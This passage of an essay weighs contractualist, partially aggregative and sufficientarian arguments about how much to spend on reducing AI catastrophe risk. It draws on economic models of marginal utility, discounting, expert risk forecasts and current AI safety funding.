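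Ex ante claims depend on what we know about each person before the outcome. Bernard's is by far the strongest, because he faces near-certain death while each of the others has a one-in-five risk. Ex post claims depend on who will actually win or lose, whoever they turn out to be. One person will die whichever option we choose, so the ex post claims on each side are equal.

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, argues that future people's claims are usually weak on both approaches. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten patients who would otherwise die. Or he can fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people, where there is a one-in-a-million risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone. His donation would halve that risk to five in ten million. In expectation, the research saves

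100 million × 0.0000005 = 50 lives,

which is 40 more than the treatment.

Ex ante, each patient's claim is about two million times as strong as each citizen's. On a partially aggregative view, the citizens' claims might still add up if they were relevant to the patients' claims. Curran therefore proposes the Sacrifice Test, under which your claim is relevant to someone else's only if you would be allowed to protect yourself instead of saving them from their loss. You may refuse to lose a leg to save a stranger's life, but you may not refuse to put up with a headache, so the loss of a leg passes the test and a headache fails.

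To apply the test to risk, Curran imagines that Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road, and that there is a very small chance a car will kill him if he crosses to help. Most people would think Harry must cross, so a tiny risk of death is not relevant to another person's near-certain death, and Arthur should therefore treat the patients.

The ex post approach seems more favourable to the research, because fifty lives are at stake and nobody needs to know whose they are. But this depends on how the risks are connected. Moreno (2022), in *Does longtermism depend on questionable forms of aggregation?*, compares 1,000 people on a ship that may sink with 1,000 people who have a dangerous disease. In each case, we can lower everyone's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points, which saves one life in expectation. If the patients' risks are independent, we have a 63%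 chance of saving at least one of them. On the ship, either everyone survives or everyone drowns, so our help has only a 0.1% chance of saving anyone.

An AI catastrophe is like the sinking ship. In Arthur's country, either 100 million people die or nobody does, so his donation cannot save just fifty. Curran therefore treats the citizens as having 100 million separate claims against death, each reduced by 99.99995% because the research is so unlikely to make a difference. If Arthur funds the research, he cannot tell the ten patients that someone else would probably have died if he had saved them instead.

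This argument depends on how little anyone can predictably do for people in the far future, not on the non-identity problem, since Curran grants that future people have the same kind of claims as the living. Money left in trust for them might reach them reliably, and Curran accepts that the objection does not apply to such projects. Those who expect future people to be very badly off might also give their claims extra weight.

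### Bed nets or AI research

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reaches a similar result by asking, as contractualists do, what we could justify to each person. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets. The argument has three steps:

1. We should prevent a few people from suffering grave harms instead of preventing trivial harms to any number of others.
2. Large and small risks of the same harm compare in the same way as grave and trivial harms.
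3. A donation to AMF lowers some people's risk of death by much more than a donation to prevent extinction lowers anyone's.

So donors should choose AMF. To support the second step, Rethink Priorities imagines that Amy has a 50% chance of dying within the hour, while 200 other people each have a 1% chance. We can remove either Amy's risk or everyone else's. Helping the 200 would save two lives in expectation, compared with half a life if we help Amy. Rethink Priorities still thinks Amy's claim probably takes priority.

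For future people, the third step relies partly on the fact that any particular person is very unlikely to exist, even once we know who the parents will be. A project that slightly lowers extinction risk therefore barely improves any one possible person's prospects. This counts heavily against claims to be born, but it should not reassure someone who expects to create misery. It hardly matters that we cannot predict which ten billion people will live under a tyranny if we know that ten billion will.

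A small chance of extreme suffering can also outweigh a much larger chance of a lesser harm. According to Rethink Priorities, halving one person's 0.02% chance of fifty years of torture could matter more than halving another's 20% chance of death. But it doubts that an AI system with both the power and the motive to torture people is likely enough to change the conclusion in practice. Moreno argues that the worst-off person who will ever live is probably in the future, simply because most people are, but that this person's claim shrinks once we multiply it by our chance of helping.

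The third step is also uncertain for people alive now. Rethink Priorities concedes that AI safety work is better than the Against Malaria Foundation, even for a contractualist, if the risk from AI is high enough and we can reduce it by enough. Moreno likewise accepts that a non-aggregationist can support work on extinction risks that people can substantially reduce. The theory therefore does not rule out spending on AI safety, and much depends on how far the money can reduce the risk.

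### When the victims are unknown

In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) accepts partial aggregation but rejects Curran's conclusion. Suppose a lottery will kill 800 of the eight million people in New York, so that each faces a one-in-10,000 risk of death. We can either stop the lottery or save Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. If we compare people one at a time by the risk each faces before the lottery is drawn, Ted has the strongest claim, so we would save him and let 800 people die. Francis thinks this is clearly wrong, and it does seem to be.

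The New Yorkers' claims must therefore be relevant to Ted's. Francis adds that the strength and relevance of a person's claim should not depend on how many others share the danger. If, instead of a lottery, there were a one-in-10,000 chance that everyone in New York would die, each New Yorker's risk would be unchanged, so their claims should still be relevant. If the alternative is to save 100 Texans from certain death, we should protect New York, because this saves 800 lives in expectation. By the same reasoning, Arthur should fund the AI research.

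Curran could reply that we expect 800 deaths in the first case and none in the second. That is true, and it may matter to someone who has to justify the decision to Ted or the Texans. But a New Yorker who asked for protection could reasonably be puzzled if we told her that she no longer had a claim because her neighbours would now die at the same time as her.

Another objection involves a new flight path that would save many passengers time but create a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If the islander's claim counts as a claim against death, it seems to make every passenger's convenience irrelevant. Curran therefore thinks we must discount claims for improbability before deciding which are relevant. Francis avoids the problem by separating whether a claim remains relevant, which depends on how badly off the person could end up, from whether it makes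 other claims irrelevant, which depends on the expected harm. The islander's claim then counts for very little and doesn't exclude the passengers' claims.

This is a better account of small risks than Curran's, but it removes much of the protection against longtermism that limited aggregation seemed to offer. It still excludes only trivial harms, such as broken nails. If a tiny risk of death or lasting misery is always relevant, such risks to enough future people can outweigh certain deaths today.

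### Trouble for partial aggregation

Risk also creates a more general problem. Francis reports about one fatal injury for every ten million car journeys in the United States. Driving to a pharmacy to buy a friend something for a migraine is surely permissible. If people make 100 million such journeys, about ten people will die so that 100 million can recover from their migraines a little sooner. Someone who holds that no number of migraines can outweigh a death must either forbid the journeys or explain why their total effect is acceptable.

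In *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio*, Horton (2020) uses risk to argue that no partially aggregative view can be adequate. As Francis describes the objection, it is bizarre to give saving an identified person from death absolute priority over preventing trivial harms, but to prevent the trivial harms instead when the victim is unknown. Francis answers that the cases differ morally because a person who will certainly die without help has a powerful complaint if we abandon them, while no one has such a complaint when many people each face a small risk.

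Wu (2021), in *Aggregation and Reductio*, argues that Horton's problem arises from a conflict between partial aggregation and certain principles about how choices at different times should fit together, not from risk. Wu rejects those principles. Horton also poses a dilemma for partial aggregation. On some versions of the view, a losing group can overtake a winning group even though the winning group gains more supporters with stronger claims, while on others, merging two losing groups and merging two winning groups can reverse the result. Hart (2025), in *Limited aggregation's non-fatal non-dilemma*, defends partial aggregation against this objection.

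These replies may be enough for someone who makes a single large donation, but they are less adequate for a government, which is responsible for the combined result of thousands of decisions that each impose small risks.

### One donor and a whole state

In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran recognises that the argument about Arthur threatens ordinary public policy. Curran's example is a city of ten million people below a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of killing them all. The government can either protect the city or pay for an expensive treatment that will save one man, Donald. Protecting the city saves 5,000 lives in expectation, but a contractualist who compares claims one at a time seems required to save Donald. Curran finds this conclusion hard to accept.

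Part of her answer is to evaluate a programme of disaster prevention as a whole. One flood wall may never save anybody, but a country that builds hundreds will almost certainly save someone. Curran doubts that this reasoning supports AI safety work, because each project has such a small effect that we would need an impractical number of them to be almost certain of saving someone.

That may be true of private donations. No living person has much of a claim to the one-in-ten-billion cut in risk that Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply for $10,000, and the same money spent on bed nets could save two or three lives. A state can reduce the risk much more. If the risk to people alive now is 10%, and a slowdown with well-funded safety research removes a tenth of it, everyone's risk of death falls by up to one percentage point, which is twenty times the reduction in the volcano case.

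The state's reduction of AI risk can also do more for each person than a bed net does for each recipient. If it costs $10 to protect a child, then at $4,000 per life saved, each child's risk of death falls by 0.25 percentage points, a quarter of the one-point reduction the state would achieve for everyone alive. Donors who save lives with bed nets also protect many children who would have survived anyway. A contractualist who takes these children's claims seriously must also take seriously people's claims to protection from a substantial AI risk.

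A one-point reduction also does well on Curran's test. Harry must cross the road to save the child because his risk is tiny. If he had a 1% chance of dying, most people would think he could refuse. Claims of this size can therefore be relevant to a dying patient's claim, and with 330 million people they add up to 3.3 million expected lives. Someone who never adds up claims would still have to save the patient, and by Rethink Priorities' verdict on Amy, a 1% risk may be too small to count even against a 50% risk. But a government that followed this rule would have to neglect almost all prevention while its hospitals had patients they could save.

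A non-aggregationist can still defend prevention. A country of 100 million people might have to choose a policy before anyone knows who will fall ill. Paying for a treatment would save 100 people, so it would raise each citizen's chance of survival by one in a million. Preventing a catastrophe would lower each citizen's risk by one in 100,000, which is ten times as good for each of them. Moreno accepts this reasoning because choosing prevention doesn't worsen anyone's prospects to benefit others. But the reasoning does not extend to distant generations, because the living already know that they are alive now and that favouring the far future would be worse for them. It therefore supports large public spending on AI safety only to the extent that the danger threatens the people who pay.

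### Luxuries are small interests too

Many of the things affluent people would give up for AI safety, such as better wine or a slightly newer phone, are trivial. If no number of broken nails can outweigh a death, no number of these losses can either. Discounting trivial interests therefore protects the living from the demands of an enormous future population less than it might seem to.

A partially aggregative view can require a larger total sacrifice than a fully aggregative one. Suppose saving one identified person would cost every American a $100 dinner. Nobody may refuse to give up a dinner to save a life, so under the Sacrifice Test the dinners are irrelevant, however many there are. The country should then spend $33 billion to save one person. On a fully aggregative view, it should not, because the money could buy a great deal of welfare elsewhere. A government that valued a life at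 $10 million would also refuse to spend that much.

Luxuries count again when the danger to each person is very small. Francis considers the screens on which airline passengers watch films. These screens account for 0.003% to 0.01% of the world economy, and air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015. If pollution is proportional to economic activity, making the screens kills 100 to 330 people a year. Few people would conclude that passengers must do without films, even though watching one is trivial compared with a death. The same applies to AI safety projects that each lower everyone's risk by a minute amount. Their beneficiaries cannot dismiss other people's luxuries, so we have to compare the total reduction in risk with the total value of the luxuries given up.

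Many small sacrifices can also add up to a large one when the same person makes them all. Giving up one dinner is trivial, but giving up every luxury for forty years is not. Someone who objects to adding up losses across different people can still add them up within a single life. How much each dollar matters to that person also depends on their wealth.

We can see the effect in the earlier example of a society that can lower the risk of lasting deprivation from 1% to 0.9%. Its 100 million members are at 200, and the threshold is 50. The policy would give each of the ten billion people in the next century a 0.1% chance of gaining 170 units, or 0.17 units in expectation. Suppose that on a partially aggregative view, a claim is relevant if it is at least a tenth as large as the strongest rival claim. The most that each living person must then give up for this policy is:

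| View | Units per living person |
|---|---|
| Non-aggregative, ex ante | 0.17 |
| Partially aggregative, ex ante | 1.7 |
| Francis's version of partial aggregation | 17 |
| Fully aggregative | 17 |
| Strong sufficientarian who counts every risk | 150 |

Strong sufficientarianism demands almost ninety times as much of the living as the ex ante partially aggregative view does, even though it seemed to limit their duties. The partially aggregative view sets a lower limit because it counts a claim only if it is at least a tenth as large as its strongest rival. If the threshold were a hundredth, the limit would rise to 17 units, the same as under full aggregation.

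## How fast extra wealth loses its value

To convert a limit of 17 or 150 units of welfare into an amount of tax, a government needs to know how much welfare people lose when they give up a dollar. A rich person usually loses less than a poor one.

Casal compares feeding a starving stranger with feeding one who is merely peckish. There are at least three reasons to feed the starving one:

- The meal does more good. This is diminishing marginal utility, the fall in the welfare people gain from each further unit as they have more.
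- Benefits matter more when they go to someone worse off, even if they are the same size. This is the prioritarian reason.
- The starving stranger does not have enough, and the peckish one does. This is the sufficientarian reason.

Diminishing marginal utility is an empirical claim about how much good a meal or a dollar does, while priority and sufficiency are moral claims about how much that good matters. Suppose an extra dollar gives someone on $400,000 a year a tenth of the welfare it would give someone on $40,000. A utilitarian values the dollar a tenth as much when it goes to the richer person. A prioritarian who gives the richer person's welfare half as much weight as the poorer person's values it a twentieth as much, and a sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis may give it no value.

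Even if an extra dollar is worth only a tenth or a twentieth as much to a rich person in the future as to someone alive today, the total benefit is still large when there are billions of rich people. Diminishing marginal utility alone therefore cannot cap duties to future generations, as sufficientarians want, though it can greatly reduce what the living owe to people who will be richer than they are.

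### Frankfurt against Lerner

The economist Abba Lerner used diminishing marginal utility to argue for equality. If each further dollar brings its owner less satisfaction, moving money from rich to poor should raise total satisfaction. According to a book review from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Frankfurt rejected this argument. In the earlier example of ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to live, the fifth unit is worth more to each person than the first four together.

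Frankfurt had other objections. People differ in how much they can enjoy, so a dollar may do less for a poor person with severe depression than for a cheerful millionaire. Money also buys many different things, so someone who is tired of apples can buy oranges. *Frankfurt's Inequality*, an article on libertarianism.org, adds that a person's hunger for one good may grow while they consume another. Some purchases are also worth little until they are complete, as when a collector may get more satisfaction from the last stamp in a set than from any of the others.

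The point about variety is weaker than it looks because people with little money tend to buy what they need most. Extra money then goes to things they need less, even if they never tire of any single good. Collections and other large purchases create jumps, but these happen at different incomes for different people and mostly even out across a population. Lerner also addressed differences between people, arguing that if we do not know who would enjoy the money more, dividing it equally gives the highest expected total enjoyment.

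That answer still assumes that marginal utility falls, and the five-unit example remains a good reason to doubt this near the point of survival. A smooth curve may reasonably describe what a comfortable American loses by paying a tax, even though it describes famine poorly.

### One number for the whole curve

Economists usually describe the curve with the elasticity of marginal utility, γ. If c is consumption, welfare in a given year is

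u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ),

or ū + log c when γ = 1. The constant ū sets how good life is compared with death, which counts as zero. An extra dollar adds welfare in proportion to c^(−γ). For someone ten times richer, it is therefore worth a tenth as much at γ = 1 and a hundredth as much at γ = 2.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, chooses ū so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption to an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year. With that average set to 1, the curve looks like this:

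| Consumption | Welfare at γ = 1 | Welfare at γ = 2 | Value of an extra dollar at γ = 1 | Value of an extra dollar at γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 | 1/10 | 1/100 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 6.99 | 1/100 | 1/10,000 |

At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare has no upper limit. At γ = 2, welfare can never exceed 7, however rich people become. Someone with ten times the average consumption already has nine-tenths of the welfare that further wealth could add to an average life. Each further dollar still adds some welfare, even though this looks a lot like having enough, so a sufficientarian must still choose a threshold and defend it on moral grounds.

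### Discounting money, and discounting lives

The same number appears in the standard rule for comparing costs today with benefits later, which economists name after Frank Ramsey:

discount rate = ρ + γg.

Here ρ is the rate at which the rule discounts future welfare merely because it comes later, and g is the growth rate of consumption. The second term, γg, accounts for richer people gaining less from an extra dollar. Someone who thinks everyone's welfare counts equally, whenever they live, can set ρ to zero and still discount future money. Kyllönen similarly says in *Intergenerational Sufficientarianism, Climate Change and Discounting on the Basis of Elasticity* that sufficientarians reject discounting for time alone but may accept it for other reasons, such as uncertainty about what future people will need.

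If ρ is zero, $1,000 that arrives in 30 years is worth this much today:

| Growth per year | Discount rate at γ = 1 | Value today | Discount rate at γ = 2 | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | $549 | 4% | $301 |
| 10% | 10% | $50 | 20% | $2.48 |

If AI raised growth to 10% a year, people in 30 years would be about twenty times richer. People today would then have very little reason to save to make them even richer.

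Discounting their lives in the same way would be a mistake. In Jones's calibration, a year of life is worth $240,000 to an average American today. At γ = 2, it would be worth about $112 million to someone twenty times richer, because an extra dollar would be worth so little to them. Discounting that sum at 20% a year for 30 years gives $278,000, slightly more than a year of life is worth now. The rise in the dollar value of life cancels the γg in the discount rate. Future people's wealth is therefore a reason to leave them less money, but not to care less about their survival.

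### Poor people in a rich future

The Ramsey rule normally uses average growth. Legal Planet's *Discount Rates and Middle-Class Stagnation* (2013) objects that this treats society as a single average earner. If the incomes of the rich are growing quickly while other people's are stagnating, the rich should have a high discount rate and everyone else a low one. A calculation based on average growth could therefore assign almost no value to an investment that is worth a great deal to most people.

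Using average consumption can greatly understate the value of extra wealth. Suppose everyone consumes $20,000 a year today, and a century of 2% growth raises the average to $140,000, with 90% of people consuming $155,000 and the other 10% only $5,000. Based on the average, an extra dollar in that future is worth as much as 2 cents today at γ = 2. If everyone then has an equal chance of receiving the dollar, it is actually worth about $1.60, nearly all of which comes from the chance that it goes to someone poor.

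Sufficientarians have a special reason to worry about this, because we cannot tell from average growth how many people are above the threshold. Timmer lists Kyllönen and Basso among those who want to bring as many people as possible above it. *Sufficientarianism and the economics of climate change* (2025) likewise argues that the ethical assumptions in climate economists' forecasts neglect considerations of justice, most clearly sufficientarian ones. In the climate scenarios that Millward-Hopkins, Saheb and Hickel examine in *Large inequalities in climate mitigation scenarios*, large income gaps between countries last for the rest of the century.

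One remedy is to base the discount rate on the median person's income. *Discounting and the Representative Median Agent* (2017) finds that this would lower British and American discount rates by about 0.25 percentage points at an inequality aversion of 1, half a point at 1.5 and a full point at 2, because median incomes had grown more slowly than average incomes over the previous two decades. This is an improvement, but a sufficientarian cannot rely on it. In the example above, the median person consumes $155,000, so the calculation would still miss everyone living on $5,000.

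Adjusting for inequality can also lower the estimated cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide if growth narrows the gaps within generations, according to *The Social Cost of Carbon with Intragenerational Inequality and Economic Uncertainty* (van der Ploeg, Groom and Emmerling, 2023). It may be better to handle discounting and inequality in separate parts of a theory, as Nesje and Piacquadio do in *Discounting and Inequality*. A sufficientarian could then replace the part about inequality with a threshold.

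*Discounting, risk and inequality* (2014) explains that uncertainty about growth generally lowers the discount rate. Suppose there is a 99% chance that everyone will be seven times richer in a century and a 1% chance that everyone will be a tenth as rich as now. At γ = 2, an extra dollar that is sure to reach them is worth 2 cents today if they are richer and $100 if they are poorer. On average it is worth $1.02, so the living should not discount it at all. The economist Martin Weitzman derived an extreme result in which a high enough chance of terrible outcomes makes the rate infinitely negative.

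The condition "sure to reach them" matters, though, because a trust fund would be worthless to people under a tyranny that confiscated it. If AI caused the poverty, preventing that would help them much more than a larger inheritance.

### What the tests of γ show

Economists can't observe γ directly, so they infer it from what governments and individuals do, or from surveys. Their estimates vary a lot.

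One method starts from income tax. If a government wants every taxpayer to lose the same amount of welfare, then

γ = log(1 − marginal tax rate) / log(1 − average tax rate).

If someone pays 20% of their income in tax and 30% on their last dollar, the tax method gives a γ of 1.6. Groom and Maddison (2019), in *New Estimates of the Elasticity of Marginal Utility for the UK*, combined this method with several others and estimated γ at about 1.5. The tax method assumes that politicians aim at equal sacrifice, which is an idealized view of how they write tax codes.

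Estimates of γ based on saving behaviour are much higher. People with a high γ dislike changes in their consumption, so they should hardly alter their saving when interest rates change. In *Intertemporal Substitution in Consumption* (1988), Robert Hall studied twentieth-century American data and found so little response that γ would have to be about 10 or more.

Studies of risk aversion support both high and low values of γ. Barsky and colleagues (1997), in *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity*, asked more than 11,000 older Americans whether they would take a new job with an even chance of doubling their income or cutting it. Nearly two-thirds refused even when the possible cut was a fifth, which implies a γ above 3.76. But Raj Chetty, in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion* (2006), inferred γ from 33 studies of how people's working hours respond to wages and wealth.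 The average was about 1, and values above 2 were hard to reconcile with any of the studies.

*Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp et al., 2018) surveyed about 200 experts on discounting. Their average recommended value for the elasticity of marginal utility was 1.35, and the median was 1. These answers may reflect moral views about inequality as well as beliefs about welfare, so they do not measure diminishing marginal utility alone.

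Happiness surveys are the most direct evidence because respondents rate how well their own lives are going. Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2008), in *The Marginal Utility of Income*, used six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Their estimates of the elasticity of marginal utility with respect to income ranged only from 1.19 to 1.34, and the combined estimate was 1.26. This consistency is impressive, but the estimates assume that a step from 5 to 6 on a happiness scale is equal to a step from 8 to 9.

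Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider values of γ from 0.7 to 2 and think this range comfortably includes the reasonable estimates. They cite Hall among their sources, although Hall's result lies far outside the range. They also acknowledge that the standard formula uses γ for both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike changes in consumption over time. These can differ from each other and from how much people care about human extinction. A γ between 1 and 1.5 seems the best guess for how quickly extra wealth loses its value.

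### Does money ever stop helping?

If money stopped improving people's lives above some level of income, that level would be a natural place for a sufficiency threshold. In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found that Americans' reports of their emotions on the previous day improved with income up to about $75,000 a year and then levelled off, which suggested that such a level exists. But when Matthew Killingsworth later used a phone app to ask people how they felt at random moments, he found that average happiness kept rising with income beyond that level.

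Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers then reanalysed the phone data from 33,391 employed American adults together in *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023). For most people, happiness rose steadily with the logarithm of income, so each doubling of income went with about the same gain in happiness. Among the least happy fifth or so, happiness rose until an income of about $100,000 and then levelled off. Among the happiest people, it rose faster above that income. The 2010 study did not detect this because its questions could not distinguish between degrees of happiness near the top of the scale.

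In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth extended the comparison to wealthy people and found that they were considerably happier than people earning more than $500,000 a year. The difference in happiness between the wealthy and people on middle incomes was nearly three times as large as the difference between people on middle and low incomes.

So these studies show no general income level above which more money stops being associated with more happiness. Happiness does level off among unhappy people, perhaps because money can relieve some kinds of misery, such as grief, only up to a point. But that finding concerns a minority of workers in one rich country, and a threshold of $100,000 a year would mean that most people in the world don't have enough. These studies also compare different people, and some of the rich may be happier for reasons other than their money.

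Given this evidence, a sufficientarian cannot defend the threshold by arguing that richer people gain nothing from extra money. Sufficientarianism could still be true, because someone may gain from a second yacht without having any claim to it.

### Gambling on growth

AI makes the value of γ much more important, because it might offer enormous wealth at some risk of killing everyone. In Jones's simplest model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% risk of extinction. People should keep using it until the risk costs them more than the growth is worth. If v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, they should stop when

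v = growth rate / yearly risk = 10% / 1% = 10.

The value of a year of life starts at 6. At γ = 1 it rises so slowly with wealth that consumption has to grow 55-fold before the value reaches 10. That takes 40 years, by which time the total risk of extinction has reached about one in three. At γ = 2, consumption has to rise by only 57%, which takes four and a half years, and the total risk is 4%. At γ = 3 the risk is 2%.

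The one-in-three figure is sensitive to the assumed yearly risk of 1%. Jones also considers a 2% risk, and calls both rates "completely made up". At 2%, people should stop using AI as soon as v reaches 5. Since v is already 6, they should not use AI at all, whatever the value of γ.

A second model replaces the yearly risk with a single gamble. If AI is safe, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%, or immediately becomes infinite in what Jones calls a singularity. AI might also halve the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking.

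| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

At γ = 2, welfare is 6 today and can never exceed 7, even with infinite consumption. If consumption would otherwise stay the same forever, people should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of losing everything to reach that maximum. But ordinary growth would in time deliver much of the gain safely. With Jones's discount rate it provides half, so the acceptable risk is half of one-seventh, or 7.1%.

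In Jones's model, people should accept larger risks if γ is between 1 and 2. At 1.26, the figure from the happiness surveys, they should accept a risk of up to 17% for 10% growth. At 1.5, they should accept up to 10%. The conclusion that only a few per cent is acceptable requires a γ of about 2 or more, which is higher than most of the direct evidence on welfare supports.

The evidence also comes from people whose incomes differ by much less than a factor of 55, and nobody has tested how much a 55-fold rise in average consumption would benefit people. New technologies might create goods much better than anything money can buy today, in which case Frankfurt's point about variety would apply on a much larger scale.

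Longer lives raise the acceptable risk because extra years do not lose value in the same way as extra money. Someone who has every possession they could want still gains by living another year. In the singularity case with γ = 2, giving the future more weight through a much lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% if lives stay the same length, but raises it from 30% to 91% if AI halves the death rate. The increase is partly because the population grows faster when death rates fall and birth rates stay the same. In another of Jones's examples, doubling life expectancy doubles the population, and a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction for that. A sufficientarian who sees no duty to create more people would not have this reason to accept the risk.

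### Rich and poor gamblers

Jones notes that poorer people should be more willing to gamble on growth. If AI carries a 2% yearly risk and γ is 2, an average American should not use it at all, but someone who consumes half as much should want to use it for more than five years, at a total risk of about 10%. People without enough have good reason to want growth, which seems to create a sufficientarian case for taking the risk.

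Redistribution, however, is a safer way to help the poor than building dangerous AI, because it does not endanger everyone's life. At γ = 2, a dollar becomes a hundred times as valuable when it moves to someone ten times poorer. The faster marginal utility falls, the more a society can achieve by sharing the wealth it already has. The case for taking that risk on behalf of the poor is strongest if the rich refuse to share, but it is then odd for the rich to cite poverty as their reason for building dangerous AI.

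At higher values of γ, the model also implies that many poor people would be better off dead. If γ = 2 and an average American values a year of life at six years' consumption, welfare falls to zero at a seventh of average consumption, or about $5,700 a year. At γ = 3 the threshold is about $11,000, and billions of people live on less than that. At γ = 1 it is only about $100. So no single γ of 2 or more fits both how highly Americans value their lives and the obvious fact that poor people's lives are worth living. Marginal utility may fall slowly at low incomes and faster at high ones.

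### How much to pay for survival

Growiec and Prettner resolve the same difficulty in the opposite way. They consider an AI system that takes over and either kills everyone at once or raises growth to 30% a year. With a discount rate of 3%, a benevolent planner should accept an extinction risk of up to 45% at γ = 1. The limit falls to 0.28% at γ = 1.5 and to about 0.001% at γ = 2.

Their limits at higher values of γ are far stricter than Jones's because they set the consumption level at which life is worth nothing so low. The published figures imply that this level is about 1/47,000 of starting consumption, or roughly a dollar a year for someone who consumes $47,000. Such a low level avoids implying that poor people's lives are not worth living, but it also means that people already have nearly all the welfare they could ever have. At γ = 1.5, it makes a year of life worth about 430 years'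 consumption, and nobody behaves as though that were true. With Jones's value of six years' consumption, the same calculation would allow a risk of about 16% instead of 0.28%.

They also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk entirely, if nobody could stop AI development. They restrict this to γ = 1, because at higher values the planner would give up almost everything or avoid building the system at all. With 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, the planner would pay the following share of consumption every year, forever:

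| Danger | Share of consumption |
|---|---|
| Certain extinction after 100 years | 92% |
| 10% risk of immediate extinction | 87.5% |
| 10% immediate risk, then a 10% risk of extinction after 50 years | 94% |
| 1% immediate risk, then a 1% risk of extinction after 50 years | 25% |

These results hardly depend on where zero lies. With Jones's value of life, the planner would still pay about 80% to remove the 10% risk. They depend much more on growth. If consumption rises by 30% a year, people who pay 87.5% of it will return to today's level in about seven years. Without such growth, they could not expect to recover so quickly.

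The figures are also the most worth paying for complete safety, which is not available at any price. In later work on safety spending, Jones considers the more practical question of how much risk each further dollar would remove, and arrives at much lower figures. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world is spending far too little on AI safety. Their calculation supports more spending if the risk is 10%, but it does not show that safety researchers could use anything close to 87.5% of consumption.

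### Why the rich should pay more to survive

A high γ weakens the duty to make future people richer and strengthens the case for spending on survival as people grow rich. The second effect is easy to overstate, because a high γ also makes large sacrifices more painful. Giving up a third of one's income means giving up increasingly important things. Suppose that a society could remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction by paying some share of its consumption every year, and that its consumption would otherwise stay constant. With Jones's value of life, the most it should pay is:

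| Consumption per person | γ = 1 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Today's American average | 45% | 38% |
| Twice that | 49% | 57% |
| Ten times that | 56% | 87% |

The higher γ justifies paying less at today's American level of consumption, but more at twice that level. A society ten times as rich could give up almost everything it had gained in exchange for safety. People who expect AI to make everyone rich therefore have a strong reason to want it to be safe, since the wealth will add little to their lives compared with what they could lose.

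The danger may come before the wealth does. People alive now would then have to pay while a dollar still matters a good deal to them. This strengthens the case for passing part of the cost on to their descendants by investing less. If those descendants are twenty times richer and γ is 2, losing a dollar reduces their welfare by 1/400 as much as it would for people alive now.

Charging everyone in the present generation the same amount would be very hard to defend. At γ = 2, someone on $10,000 a year loses about a hundred times as much welfare from a $100 tax as someone on $100,000 does. Even at γ = 1, they lose ten times as much.

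## What each view would pay to reduce AI risk

A rule that charges the rich more than the poor divides the cost of reducing AI risk, but it doesn't determine how much to spend in total. To decide that, a government needs to know how likely an AI catastrophe is and how much safer an additional dollar would make people. Forecasters have tried to estimate the likelihood of catastrophe, but hardly anyone has measured the effect of additional spending, which matters just as much.

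### How large is the risk?

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI experts. In a May and June 2026 survey, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the panel estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median answers depended heavily on how quickly AI improves before 2030.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
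|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. If progress is rapid, the median expert attributes about two-thirds of such catastrophic risk this century to AI.

These forecasts cover mass death rather than lasting deprivation. The closest figure for lasting deprivation is a roughly 25% chance, if AI progress is rapid, that two of the eight largest democracies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Countries can recover from authoritarian rule, so this figure is a poor guide to the risk of permanent tyranny.

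Nobody can check these forecasts against a record of past AI catastrophes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and adds that some people use "doom" to mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation. People also disagree about whether researchers worry about extinction at all. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which researchers' concerns were mostly more immediate and social. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the criticism that speculative scenarios distract from harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. These findings are a reason not to treat the forecasts as measurements, but they do not refute them, because a researcher can worry mainly about discrimination and still think there is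 a 5% chance of catastrophe.

### What people spend now

Philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown very quickly. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, reports totals of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building the field, and expects more than $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026).

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main funders, and its figures add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion in 2026. The 2026 total is uncertain. It counts some money twice because funders also give through one another. It also includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI resilience grants by November, and $200 million from Longview Philanthropy, based on a target that Longview has since removed from its website. Without those two entries,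 the total is $1.4 billion.

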